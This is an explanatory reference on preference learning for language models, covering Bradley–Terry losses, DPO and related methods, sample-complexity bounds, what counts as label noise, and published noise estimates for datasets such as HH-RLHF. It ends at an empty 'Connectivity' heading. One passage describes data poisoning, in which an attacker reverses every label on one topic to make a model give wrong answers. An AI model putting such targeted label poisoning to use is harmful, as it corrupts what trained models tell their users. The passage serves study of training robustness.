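# Sample complexity and robustness of preference learning under label noise

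## Learning from pairwise preferences and measuring success

Preference learning trains a model on comparisons. Someone marks the better of two candidates, and a fitting procedure turns many such marks into a rule that can also rank candidates nobody has compared. Statisticians have long used the method to rate chess players and sports teams. Language model developers use it to shape how a model answers, because people can often tell which of two answers is better when they could not easily write an ideal one.

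Preference datasets vary widely in size. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives about 33,000 prompts with compared responses for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe was standard around the launch of ChatGPT, and about a million preference pairs for Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024. Newer recipes use more of their compute for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as in mathematics, but they still use preference data. The last stage of DeepSeek R1's training, for example, combines checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

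Some labels in preference datasets are wrong. Whether these errors harm the result depends on the number of labels, how different the compared responses are, and how success is measured. A model can rank new pairs correctly and still have learned the wrong reward values or produce poor responses.

### From an annotator's mark to a training loss

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" A model that already follows instructions writes two responses. Response a explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, while response b attributes the colour to reflection from the sea. An annotator chooses response a. The dataset stores this comparison as a triple of texts: the prompt x, the preferred response y_w (w for "win") and the rejected response y_l (l for "loss"). The triple doesn't include a score or any record of how clear the choice was.

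Turning marks into numbers requires an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. It gives every response a true reward r, a single number for its quality, and sets

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the reward gap is 1 and an annotator prefers a with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. A gap of 3 raises this to 0.95, and a gap of 0 makes both choices equally likely. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 as rewards of 2 and 1, so the absolute level of reward cannot be determined from comparisons. The formula also implies that when the gap is 1, annotators pick the lower-reward response about 27% of the time. Whether those picks count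 as errors depends on the definition of noise.

A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number. They then choose the weights that make the recorded marks as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. For one preference pair this means minimizing

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

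and the training objective is the average of this loss over all N pairs. If the network currently scores a above b by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores b above a by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training widens the gap in the direction of the mark, and since the formula contains nothing about the mark's reliability, a wrong mark pushes just as definitely the wrong way.

In the classic pipeline, reinforcement learning follows. Developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, and they subtract a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

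### DPO's implicit reward and the learned margin

DPO removes the separate reward model. The derivation by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begins from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution. Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the starting model, or reference model, gives to response y. The best model for a reward r is then

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

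where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) is impractical because it requires summing over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. The remaining term in each reward, β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], is the implicit reward, where π_θ is the model being trained. It is positive when training has made the response more likely and negative when less likely. The learned margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected response.

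Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response from −40 to −38 and lowers that of the rejected response from −30 to −36. The implicit rewards are +0.2 and −0.6, so the learned margin is 0.8. DPO uses this margin in place of the reward model's score difference, which gives a loss of −log σ(0.8) ≈ 0.37. Every margin is zero at the start of training because π_θ and π_ref are the same. DPO scales each pair's update by β and by a weight of σ(−margin). This weight is 0.88 for a pair that the model ranks wrongly with a margin of −2, and 0.12 for one that it ranks correctly with a margin of +2.

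### One formula for DPO, IPO and SLiC

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes DPO and a family of related methods with a single formula. Each method minimizes the average of f(z) over the training pairs, where z is the learned margin of a pair, and the methods differ only in the function f. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO (identity preference optimization) a squared loss, and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) a hinge loss, which falls linearly to zero and stays there.

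All of them are based on an ordinary classification problem. Ideally, one would minimize the number of pairs whose margin is on the wrong side of zero, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Each f is a convex substitute for that count. The values below, calculated for this reference, use the formulas in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025).

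| Learned margin z | DPO: −log σ(z) | IPO: (z − 1/2)² | SLiC: max(0, 1 − z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 6.25 | 0.00 |

Tang and colleagues use different notation for IPO, writing it as (z − 1)², but the method is the same with β rescaled. The family's version of SLiC simplifies the original method of Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023). In *SLiC-HF*, the original method applies the hinge to plain log-probabilities, without dividing by a reference model, and adds a second term that keeps the model close to a set of target texts.

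All three curves slope downward at zero, so training starts by pushing every margin up. At large margins they differ: the hinge loss is flat beyond 1, the squared loss pulls the margin back towards 1/2, and the logistic loss keeps falling. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, points out that when every label for a pair goes the same way, DPO's optimal margin is infinite, the rejected response ends with probability zero, and the penalty β no longer restrains the policy. This happens easily in small samples. If 80 percent of people prefer a response, three independent labels all agree with that majority about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). In a small test with three possible responses, each pair compared once, DPO drove the winner's probability to one at every penalty strength, while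 IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong.

The choice of f also determines what the fitted rewards mean. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that IPO sets a target margin of 1/2 for every pair, whereas DPO tries to match the true reward gap. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the ideal fit under the logistic loss recovers the true rewards up to a constant for each prompt. Under the squared loss, as Tang and colleagues note, the ideal fit recovers a response's average chance of beating the alternatives, even if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold. Comparing IPO's margins with true reward gaps would therefore be a mistake even with perfect labels.

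### Three measures of success

Preference risk is the probability that the trained model ranks a new, correctly labelled pair the wrong way round. In Im and Li's definition, a pair counts as an error when its learned margin is zero or negative. A model can have a positive margin on a pair and still be more likely to write the rejected response. In the DPO example above, the margin was 0.8, but the rejected response remained about seven times as likely, with a log-probability of −36 against −38 for the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the same can happen with IPO. If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, a pair can reach zero loss while the rejected response is still more likely.

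Estimation error is the distance between what the model has learned and the truth. For rewards, it makes sense to compare the learned gaps with the true gaps, since the absolute level is arbitrary. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) measures the distance between the fitted parameters and those of the ideal model, weighting each direction by how much the training pairs vary along it.

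In this field, a policy is a language model treated as a rule for choosing responses. Its shortfall in reward measures the quality of the responses themselves. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues define the shortfall as the average true reward of the ideal policy minus that of the trained policy, where the ideal policy is the exact solution of the penalized objective under the true reward.

In an example calculated for this reference, the measures give conflicting results. One prompt has three possible responses with true rewards A = 3, B = 2.8 and C = 0. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, β is 1, and the three pairs of responses appear equally often in the test. A separate policy is then optimized exactly against each of three reward models.

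| Learned rewards (A, B, C) | Preference risk | Largest error in a reward gap | Shortfall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed: 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.80 |
| Swapped: 2.8, 3.0, 0 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Tripled: 9, 8.4, 0 | 0 | 6.0 | −0.10 |

The compressed rewards rank the responses correctly but yield by far the worst policy, because they barely distinguish C, a bad response, from the two good ones. Swapping A and B gets a third of the pairs wrong but barely hurts the policy, since A and B are nearly equally good. The tripled rewards have the largest estimation error, yet their policy earns slightly more true reward than the ideal one by moving further from the reference model than the penalty was meant to allow.

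Results on real training procedures are similar. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy can make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow compared with a very inaccurate one. This happens when reward variance is low, meaning that the responses the policy is likely to write get nearly the same score. The time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Developers often normalize the scale of rewards, which would help the compressed model in the table, but this cannot separate likely responses that the reward model scores almost alike.

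In synthetic experiments, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that some reward errors speed up learning for a simplified class of policies. Training can stall around mediocre responses that the policy already produces often, and a mistakenly low score for such a response moves the policy past it. When they adjusted accuracy measures for the harm caused by each error, the adjusted measures usually tracked final performance better than plain accuracy did, though the link could still be weak.

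A good result on one measure sometimes guarantees a good result on another. If the error in every learned gap is smaller than the true gap, every pair is ordered correctly and the preference risk is zero. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved, for a simple class of policies, that the shortfall is at most a constant times the estimation error. Neither inference holds in reverse, and the compressed rewards example shows that a preference risk of zero guarantees neither accurate gaps nor a good policy.

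### How to read a bound

Sample complexity is the number of labelled pairs, N, needed to bring a given error below a given level. N means little unless the error is specified. Suppose independent annotators compare the same three responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. One label is enough to rank A against C correctly with 95 percent probability, because σ(3) ≈ 0.95. Ranking A against B by majority vote with the same confidence takes about 270 labels, because σ(0.2) is only 0.55 (calculated for this reference with a normal approximation). If the aim is only to keep the shortfall in reward small, the order of A and B hardly matters and most of those 270 labels are unnecessary.

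Such results are usually given as high-probability bounds, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than some expression that shrinks as N grows. The probability is over the random sampling of the data. With δ = 0.05, if many teams each collected N fresh pairs in the same way and trained on them, at least 95 percent of the teams should have an error within the bound, but the others could be far above it.

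When the error is a preference risk, the guarantee involves two probabilities. Im and Li's main theorem bounds the probability of misranking a new pair, and this bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²) over training sets, where d is the number of dimensions in the model's embeddings. The probability that the bound fails is therefore at most about 16 percent at N = 25, the smallest size the theorem covers, and about 0.4 percent at N = 1,000.

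Turning a bound round gives a sample complexity. For DPO with correct labels, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues obtain a shortfall of at most Δ once

N ≥ κd / (Δ²s²β²),

up to a constant factor. Here d is the number of trainable parameters in a log-linear policy, a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. The symbol s stands for the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the margins that the policy class allows. The number κ measures coverage. It is large when the starting model's responses hardly vary in some direction that matters for another policy, and if they do not vary at all in some direction, the guarantee lapses.

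Halving the permitted shortfall Δ quadruples the number of labels required, because Δ is squared. Greater confidence requires few extra labels by comparison. δ enters the underlying bound only through log(1/δ), which rises from 3.0 to 6.9 as δ falls from 0.05 to 0.001, and the bound adds this term to d, which may be in the thousands. The slope s can matter far more. It is at most 1/4, but with β = 1 and policy scores allowed to range between −1 and 1, the theorem's formula gives s = 0.018, which makes the required N about 200 times what it would be at 1/4 (calculated for this reference). The proof has to cover the most extreme margins the policy class permits, even if few real pairs come near them, so the resulting N is enough for the guarantee but may be far more than a given training run needs.

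## What counts as noise in a preference label

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators pick the lower-reward response about 27% of the time when the reward gap is 1. Researchers treat these picks in two ways. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, call a label noisy whenever it contradicts the order of the true rewards, so all of these picks are errors. Others treat the probability itself as the true preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption behind this view, which is that one response has a fixed probability of beating another, each label is a sample from that probability, and enough labels reveal it. The lower-reward picks are then informative because their frequency shows how small the reward gap is, and only label reversals on top of this sampling count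 as noise. The noise rate of the same dataset can therefore differ greatly between the two definitions.

### The kinds of noise on a single pair

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps to distinguish the kinds of noise. The prompt asks for the capital of Australia. Response a names Canberra and adds that it was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. Response b names Sydney, on the grounds that it is the largest city. Suppose the reward gap is 2.2, so that people choose a with probability 0.9 under the Bradley–Terry model.

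Random flips affect every pair with the same probability. Im and Li define them by starting with a dataset in which every label is correct and reversing each label independently with probability ε. With ε = 0.2, a pair that sets a good essay against gibberish has a one-in-five chance of a wrong label, and so does a pair of nearly identical answers. Misclicks come close to this pattern, as would a bug that swaps two columns in random rows of a file.

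Bradley–Terry uncertainty depends on the reward gap. In what Im and Li call the ω-uncertain model,

P(a preferred to b) = σ((r(a) − r(b))/ω),

where ω sets how unpredictable the labels are. For the Canberra pair, 10% of labels favour Sydney at ω = 1 and 25% at ω = 2. If response b also named Canberra and were only slightly less clear, with a reward gap of 0.1, it would receive 47.5% of the labels at ω = 1, which is almost a coin toss. Gao and colleagues call this stochastic noise. They also define a Gaussian version, meant for labels from an imperfect reward model: the labeller adds a random error to each response's true reward and picks the higher total. Again the close pairs receive most of the wrong labels.

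Pair-dependent noise is the general case. Zhu and colleagues let the probability η that a label reverses the true preference differ from pair to pair. Random flips correspond to a constant η = ε. If the higher-reward response always counts as the right answer, Bradley–Terry uncertainty corresponds to η = 1 − σ(gap/ω). But η need not depend on the reward gap. If 60% of annotators mistakenly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then η = 0.6 despite the large gap, and adding annotators makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong. A majority of three annotators picks Sydney about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about 98% of the time (calculated for this reference).

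The average flip rate fully describes random flips, but it gives almost no information about adversarial flips, which someone chooses deliberately. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, considers an annotator who ranks malicious text highly to steer the model. To make a model give wrong answers about Australia, an attacker could reverse every label on Australian geography and leave the other 99% of the dataset alone. The average flip rate would be only 1%, but the label on the Canberra pair would certainly be wrong.

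Annotators can disagree without anyone making an error. Suppose one response is just the word "Canberra" and the other adds background. A student writing an essay may prefer the background, while someone filling in a crossword may prefer the single word. Both labels are correct for the people who gave them. If annotators split evenly, their labels look like coin tosses, but rechecking them will not resolve the disagreement because there is no mistake to find.

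Some splits of this kind do not reflect settled views, however. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separates genuine preferences, which hold steady over time and across wordings, from responses that only look like them. People sometimes answer without holding any view, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. They may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Or the question may be ambiguous. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they are answering different questions. Each can answer consistently, so repeating the question will not expose the problem.

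Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing a over b in 75% of contexts can reflect a real but weak preference that is worth training on. But they object that the usual statistical models cannot distinguish such a preference from variation with no preference behind it. The distinction matters in practice because removing the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets of human feedback changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues expect far less trouble when one response is clearly better, as when naming Canberra rather than Sydney as Australia's capital, than with questions about values. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the related possibility that labels shift with the annotator's state at the time. Averaging many labels would not remove such a shift if it affected most of them in the same direction.

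### Why flips and close calls look the same

Suppose annotators truly prefer response a with probability p, and random flips then strike their labels. A recorded label favours a either because an annotator chose a and no flip occurred, or because an annotator chose b and a flip reversed it. The observed probability is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Without flips, a reward gap of 1.05 instead of 2.2 gives the same 0.74, as does the original gap with ω = 2.1. A thousand labels on this one pair would give a more precise estimate of the 0.74, but they could not show which explanation is right.

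A single label is even less informative. Out of 100 labels on the Canberra pair, 26 would favour Sydney on average, of which 18 are flipped votes for Canberra and 8 are unflipped votes for Sydney. Another 2 votes for Sydney are flipped and go unnoticed among the labels for Canberra. Even someone who knew p and ε exactly could only say that a label favouring Sydney has a 69% chance of being a flip (calculated for this reference). In practice nobody knows either number, and many datasets have just one label per pair.

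Comparing pairs with different quality gaps can help distinguish random flips from close calls. If labels are flipped at random with probability ε, the better response wins at most 1 − ε of the time, so with ε = 0.2 even a much worse response wins at least 20% of the time. If close calls are the only source of disagreement, the better response's share of wins approaches 100% as the gap grows. Repeated labels on very easy pairs would therefore give an estimate of ε, provided that flips are as common on those pairs as on others.

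A further check uses a third response, c, which is as far below b as b is below a. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps. Suppose labels favour a over b and b over c 74% of the time each. They should then favour a over c 89% of the time if there are no flips, but only 79% of the time if ε = 0.2 (calculated for this reference). This check needs many labels per pair and assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly, since a departure from it could produce the same shortfall.

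The model in training can also provide evidence about a label, because it has learned from many other pairs. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, softly sort each label as clean, flipped or tied. They rescale the learned margin for the pair using the recent average and spread of margins. A large positive value is evidence for a clean label, a large negative value for a flip, and a value near zero for a tie. Training then reinforces the label, reverses it, or discourages a strong margin in either direction. *PLC-DPO* does not present the resulting weights as calibrated probabilities, and its tie state includes pairs on which the model has too little evidence. The method also depends on what the model has already learned, so a correct label for Canberra will look like a flip if the model has absorbed the misconception about Sydney from other pairs.

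Close calls can produce high noise rates even when annotators make no mistakes. Gao and colleagues built artificial datasets by sampling responses from a small language model, scoring them with a larger reward model and drawing labels from the ω-uncertain formula. The labels contradicted the reward order for 30% of dialogue pairs at ω = 1.06 and 20% of Reddit summary pairs at ω = 0.9. Interpolating between their settings gives about 29% for dialogues and 21% for summaries at ω = 1, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model (calculated for this reference). If the reward model's scale matches that of human choices, people who behave exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes would produce these rates. Close pairs are common in real data too. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) notes that developers usually sample both responses from the same model, and that most of the resulting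 pairs show only a weak preference.

### From agreement to error

Since the right answer for a pair is seldom known, researchers often measure how often two annotators agree. Suppose each annotator errs with probability e, independently of the other. They agree when both are right, with probability (1 − e)², or both wrong, with probability e². The agreement rate is therefore

A = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e),

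and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2.

An agreement rate of 73% implies an error rate e of about 16%. The disagreement rate of 27% is much higher than e because a mistake by just one annotator causes a disagreement. The equation has a second solution, 84%, in which both annotators are usually wrong, and the agreement rate alone cannot rule it out.

The conversion assumes that every pair has a right answer and that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that nobody errs, and annotators guess on the other half. They agree on all the easy pairs and half the hard ones, for 75% agreement overall. The formula converts this to an error rate of 15%, but the true average is 25%. Whenever difficulty varies and annotators err independently on each pair, the formula underestimates the average error rate, because agreement depends on the square of 1 − 2e and a few easy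 pairs raise it disproportionately (calculated for this reference).

Some comparisons are harder to judge than others. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human judges agreed on about 70% of comparisons between models of similar strength, and on nearly 100% when one model was much stronger.

A different problem arises when a comparison has no right answer. In the example with 75% agreement, annotators may be guessing on the hard half because the two responses are equally good, in which case none of their labels is wrong and the error rate is zero. Ties can make agreement look poor even when annotators rarely contradict each other. In comparisons of research ideas, *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) found that human annotators gave the same verdict only 44% of the time but avoided opposite verdicts 90% of the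 time. The formula has no solution at 44%, because two annotators with equal, independent errors and only two options must agree at least half the time.

Shared errors, by contrast, make the conversion underestimate the error rate. If every annotator believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they agree on every label and the formula gives an error rate of zero.

Asking the same person twice rules out differences between people as a source of disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Treating the two sessions as independent annotators gives an error rate of 20% overall, 15% for the strong preferences and 29% for the slight ones (calculated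 for this reference). The sample is small, and the repeat test also misses errors that a person makes both times. For example, someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia in the first session will probably still think so three days later.

### Where the published figures come from

The often repeated range of 20–40% for label noise comes from Gao and colleagues, who collected noise rates from earlier work. Those rates run from 15% to just over 41%, and many are for labels from AI judges or reward models. The figure for human labels, 19–37%, comes from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench benchmark, in which people compared answers to 80 questions.

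The ends of Gao and colleagues' range, 19% and 37%, are disagreement rates between human judges in MT-Bench, who agreed on 81% of comparisons when neither declared a tie and on 63% when ties counted as a third verdict. A disagreement rate equals an error rate only if one of the two judges is always right. Under the assumptions of the conversion formula, 81% agreement means an error rate of about 11%. The 37% is even harder to interpret as an error rate because most of it involves ties. The judges picked opposite winners in roughly 13% of all comparisons, and only one of them declared a tie in another 24% (calculated for this reference from the vote counts for the first question in each conversation). Gao and colleagues also attribute these labels to crowd workers, but Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they considered more skilled than the average crowd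 worker.

Another common figure, that more than 25% of HH-RLHF is noise, is a rate of disagreement with reward models. HH-RLHF is an Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 training pairs, in which people compared responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. Im and Li repeat the figure from Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024). *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* compared the labels with the rankings of eight high-scoring reward models. For 7.1% of pairs, none of the eight agreed with the human label, and for another 18.7% only one to three did. Together these are 25.8% of pairs, but the reward models also make mistakes and often disagreed with one another.

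Yeh and colleagues then had three annotators check 160 pairs by hand. The annotators could choose either response, "both are good" or "both are bad". Clear mistakes were common among the labels that conflicted with all eight reward models. In one such pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The preferred response suggests asking the dog, while the rejected one suggests a dog bed and toys. Where the annotators also voted against the original label in this group, they attributed 64% of cases to mislabelling. Even if 64% of the whole group were mislabelled, that would be less than 5% of the dataset, though there may be more mistakes among the other pairs.

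When the three annotators disagreed with one another, mislabelling explained only 2% of cases. Nearly all the rest came from subjective questions, different criteria, or different thresholds for calling a response good enough. In the harmlessness part of the dataset, where 39% of labels had little or no support from the reward models, the three annotators often marked both responses as bad, but the original annotators had been required to pick one.

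Later checks of HH-RLHF used other methods. Song, Watson and colleagues (*First-Order In-Context Shapley*, 2026) had a language model check pairs whose labels seemed to clash with those of similar prompts. The model confirmed errors 2.2 times as often among these pairs as among random ones, so the error rate among them would overstate the noise in the whole dataset. Pan, Yang and colleagues (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, 2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained classifier gives a low probability. Wu (*Aligning to Illusions*, 2026) had 50 people choose between responses from the dataset in an experiment on whether people notice when someone swaps their choice. Wu also quotes an agreement rate from the dataset's creators.

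| Source | What the label in HH-RLHF was compared with | Disagreed or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Eight reward models, at most three agreeing | 25.8% |
| Dataset's creators, quoted by Wu | Researchers' own judgements | 37% |
| Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab's classifier | 39.0% |
| Wu | New participants' choices | 43.9% |

The 39% reported by Pan and colleagues is probably not the share of pairs with reversed labels. Their 321,600 samples are exactly twice the number of training pairs, and their method scores one response at a time, which suggests that Cleanlab evaluated each response without comparing it with the other one in the pair. A mediocre response can be correctly labeled as preferred over a bad one or as rejected for a good one, so its label will often look wrong when the response is considered alone.

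The two figures from human comparisons measure disagreement, so they must be converted to error rates. If researchers and annotators are equally error-prone, their 63% agreement implies that each group is wrong about 25% of the time. If their error rates e₁ and e₂ differ, the formula is (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. If the dataset's labels are wrong 25% of the time, the 56.1% agreement in Wu implies that the new participants were wrong about 38% of the time (calculated for this reference). Less careful participants could therefore explain most of the gap between the 37% and 43.9% disagreement rates, and either rate could include many pairs without a right answer.

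Estimates for other datasets vary just as much. Pan and colleagues report that Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, which has human ratings, and 6.1% of UltraFeedback, which has ratings from a language model. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked preference pairs from both datasets with an independent reward model, and its ranking differed from the label for 20–30% of them. They suspect that some of those pairs contain nearly identical responses. A dataset of programming answers had fewer such conflicts, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot.

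Neither method would necessarily catch a systematic fault. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback had a scoring bug, and that correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

Simulated robot control is one of the few settings where the true reward is known. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the programmed reward on two versions of a task with a simulated hand and a pen. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one version and 55% in the other. The paper treats the labels as very noisy, but careless guessing would contradict the reward only about 50% of the time. If the higher rates are not due to chance, the annotators were probably judging something other than what the reward measures, such as how natural the movement looked.

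## What it means for responses to be well separated

When label noise follows the Bradley–Terry model, most wrong labels occur on pairs of similar quality, so developers often look for pairs whose responses are well separated. But papers use "separation" and "margin" for three different quantities, and two responses can be far apart on one and close on another.

### Reward gap, embeddings and learned margin

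The reward gap is the difference in true reward between two responses. It does not depend on any model. Nobody can observe it directly, so developers estimate it from annotators' ratings or a reward model's scores.

Separation in embeddings, the vectors of numbers a network uses to represent text, depends on the model. Im and Li study prompts that have the same two possible responses, such as "yes" and "no", and fall into two classes according to which response is right. The classes are well separated when their mean directions form a wide angle and the concentration γ is high, as it was in the Llama model they measured.

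The learned margin comes from training. In DPO it starts at zero for every pair, even one that sets a perfect answer against gibberish.

If only correct proofs have any value, a correct proof and a copy with one wrong digit have the largest possible reward gap, but their texts are almost identical and their embeddings may be too. A reward model's last layer multiplies the embedding by a weight vector, so the difference between two scores cannot exceed the length of that vector times the distance between the embeddings. To produce a score difference of 3, the vector's length must be at least 3 if the embeddings are 1 apart, and at least 30 if they are 0.1 apart. Weights that large also magnify irrelevant differences between texts.

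Such pairs are hard for models. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) pairs correct proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, with faulty versions. Some faults are tiny, such as using hypothesis h2 where the proof needs h1. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025, scored the correct proof higher in 70.1% of pairs. When it saw both proofs together, it picked the correct one in both orders of presentation only 59.8% of the time. These figures also cover larger faults, such as long but flawed proofs. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reports a sharp drop in error detection after a single change to a written proof, such as "=" to "≠" or x² to x³.

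Those tests measure judgements rather than embeddings, so text encoders, networks built to produce embeddings, provide more direct evidence. According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), they often place a sentence close to its negation, as with "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". The distinction may still appear in a few dimensions that have little effect on the overall distance. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) starts from that hypothesis and gives more weight to the dimensions that help detect negation.

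The reverse is also common. Two equally good birthday poems, one about sailing and one about cake, have very different embeddings but a reward gap of zero.

The learned margin can have the opposite sign from an estimated gap. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, describe a pair in which a reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points higher than the correct one. The language model's own margin for that label was −5.5, so it ranked the correct answer higher. A developer who kept only pairs with large estimated gaps would have kept this wrong label.

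### Why a gap protects the ranking

Suppose response a is truly better than response b by 2. If the error in the learned gap is less than 2, the learned gap lies between 0 and 4, so the model still ranks a first. With a true gap of 0.3, an error of up to 1.5 could put the learned gap anywhere from −1.2 to 1.8, and the order might reverse. In general, the model ranks the responses correctly whenever the error in the learned gap is smaller than the true gap.

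The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an error that widens the gap doesn't change which response ranks higher. In the earlier example of three responses, tripling every reward produced an error of 6 on a gap of 3 without changing the ranking.

A similar argument applies when quality comes in whole-number levels. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) considers a reward model whose score rises by a fixed step with each level, plus an error for each response. If every error is smaller than half a step, two errors together cannot cancel a full step, so the model correctly orders every pair of responses from different levels. It can still give different scores to equally good responses.

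Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn the argument about gaps into a guarantee for a trained reward model. Pick any threshold k. The model ranks a pair correctly if the true gap is at least k and the error in the learned gap is below k. The share of such pairs is at least the share with a gap of k or more, minus the share with an error of k or more. By Markov's inequality, the second share is at most the mean squared error divided by k². Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the mean squared error is at most a constant times C/λ, where C is a complexity term and λ is the connectivity. Together these steps give

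accuracy ≥ P(gap ≥ k) − D·C/(k²λ),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, where D is a constant. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, or one minus the preference risk. The bound holds for every k, so the best choice of k gives the strongest guarantee.

Suppose 90% of test pairs have a gap of at least 0.5 and 60% have a gap of at least 1. The table shows the guaranteed accuracy for different errors (calculated for this reference).

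| Mean squared error of learned gaps | Guarantee with k = 0.5 | Guarantee with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86% | 59% |
| 0.05 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.20 | 10% | 40% |

When the error is small, the guarantee can draw on fairly close pairs. When it is large, only the widest gaps help.

The complexity term C measures how easily the candidate reward models could fit random labels, and it includes an allowance for the chosen confidence level. For simple classes of model, C shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If every gap is halved, C must then fall to a quarter of its value, which takes 16 times as many labels. That is pessimistic, since ranking the two responses in the earlier example by majority vote took about 270 labels with a gap of 0.2 and would take about 1,080, only four times as many, with a gap of 0.1 (calculated for this reference).

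C also involves dividing by the smallest slope of the logistic curve, as does the DPO bound of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. If rewards range from −5 to 5, that slope is 0.000045 (calculated for this reference). At a gap of 10, almost all labels agree, so it is hard to tell from the labels whether the gap is 9 or 10, though the difference doesn't affect the ranking.

The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. It therefore allows for disagreement when two responses have similar rewards, but not for additional random label flips.

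### Connectivity

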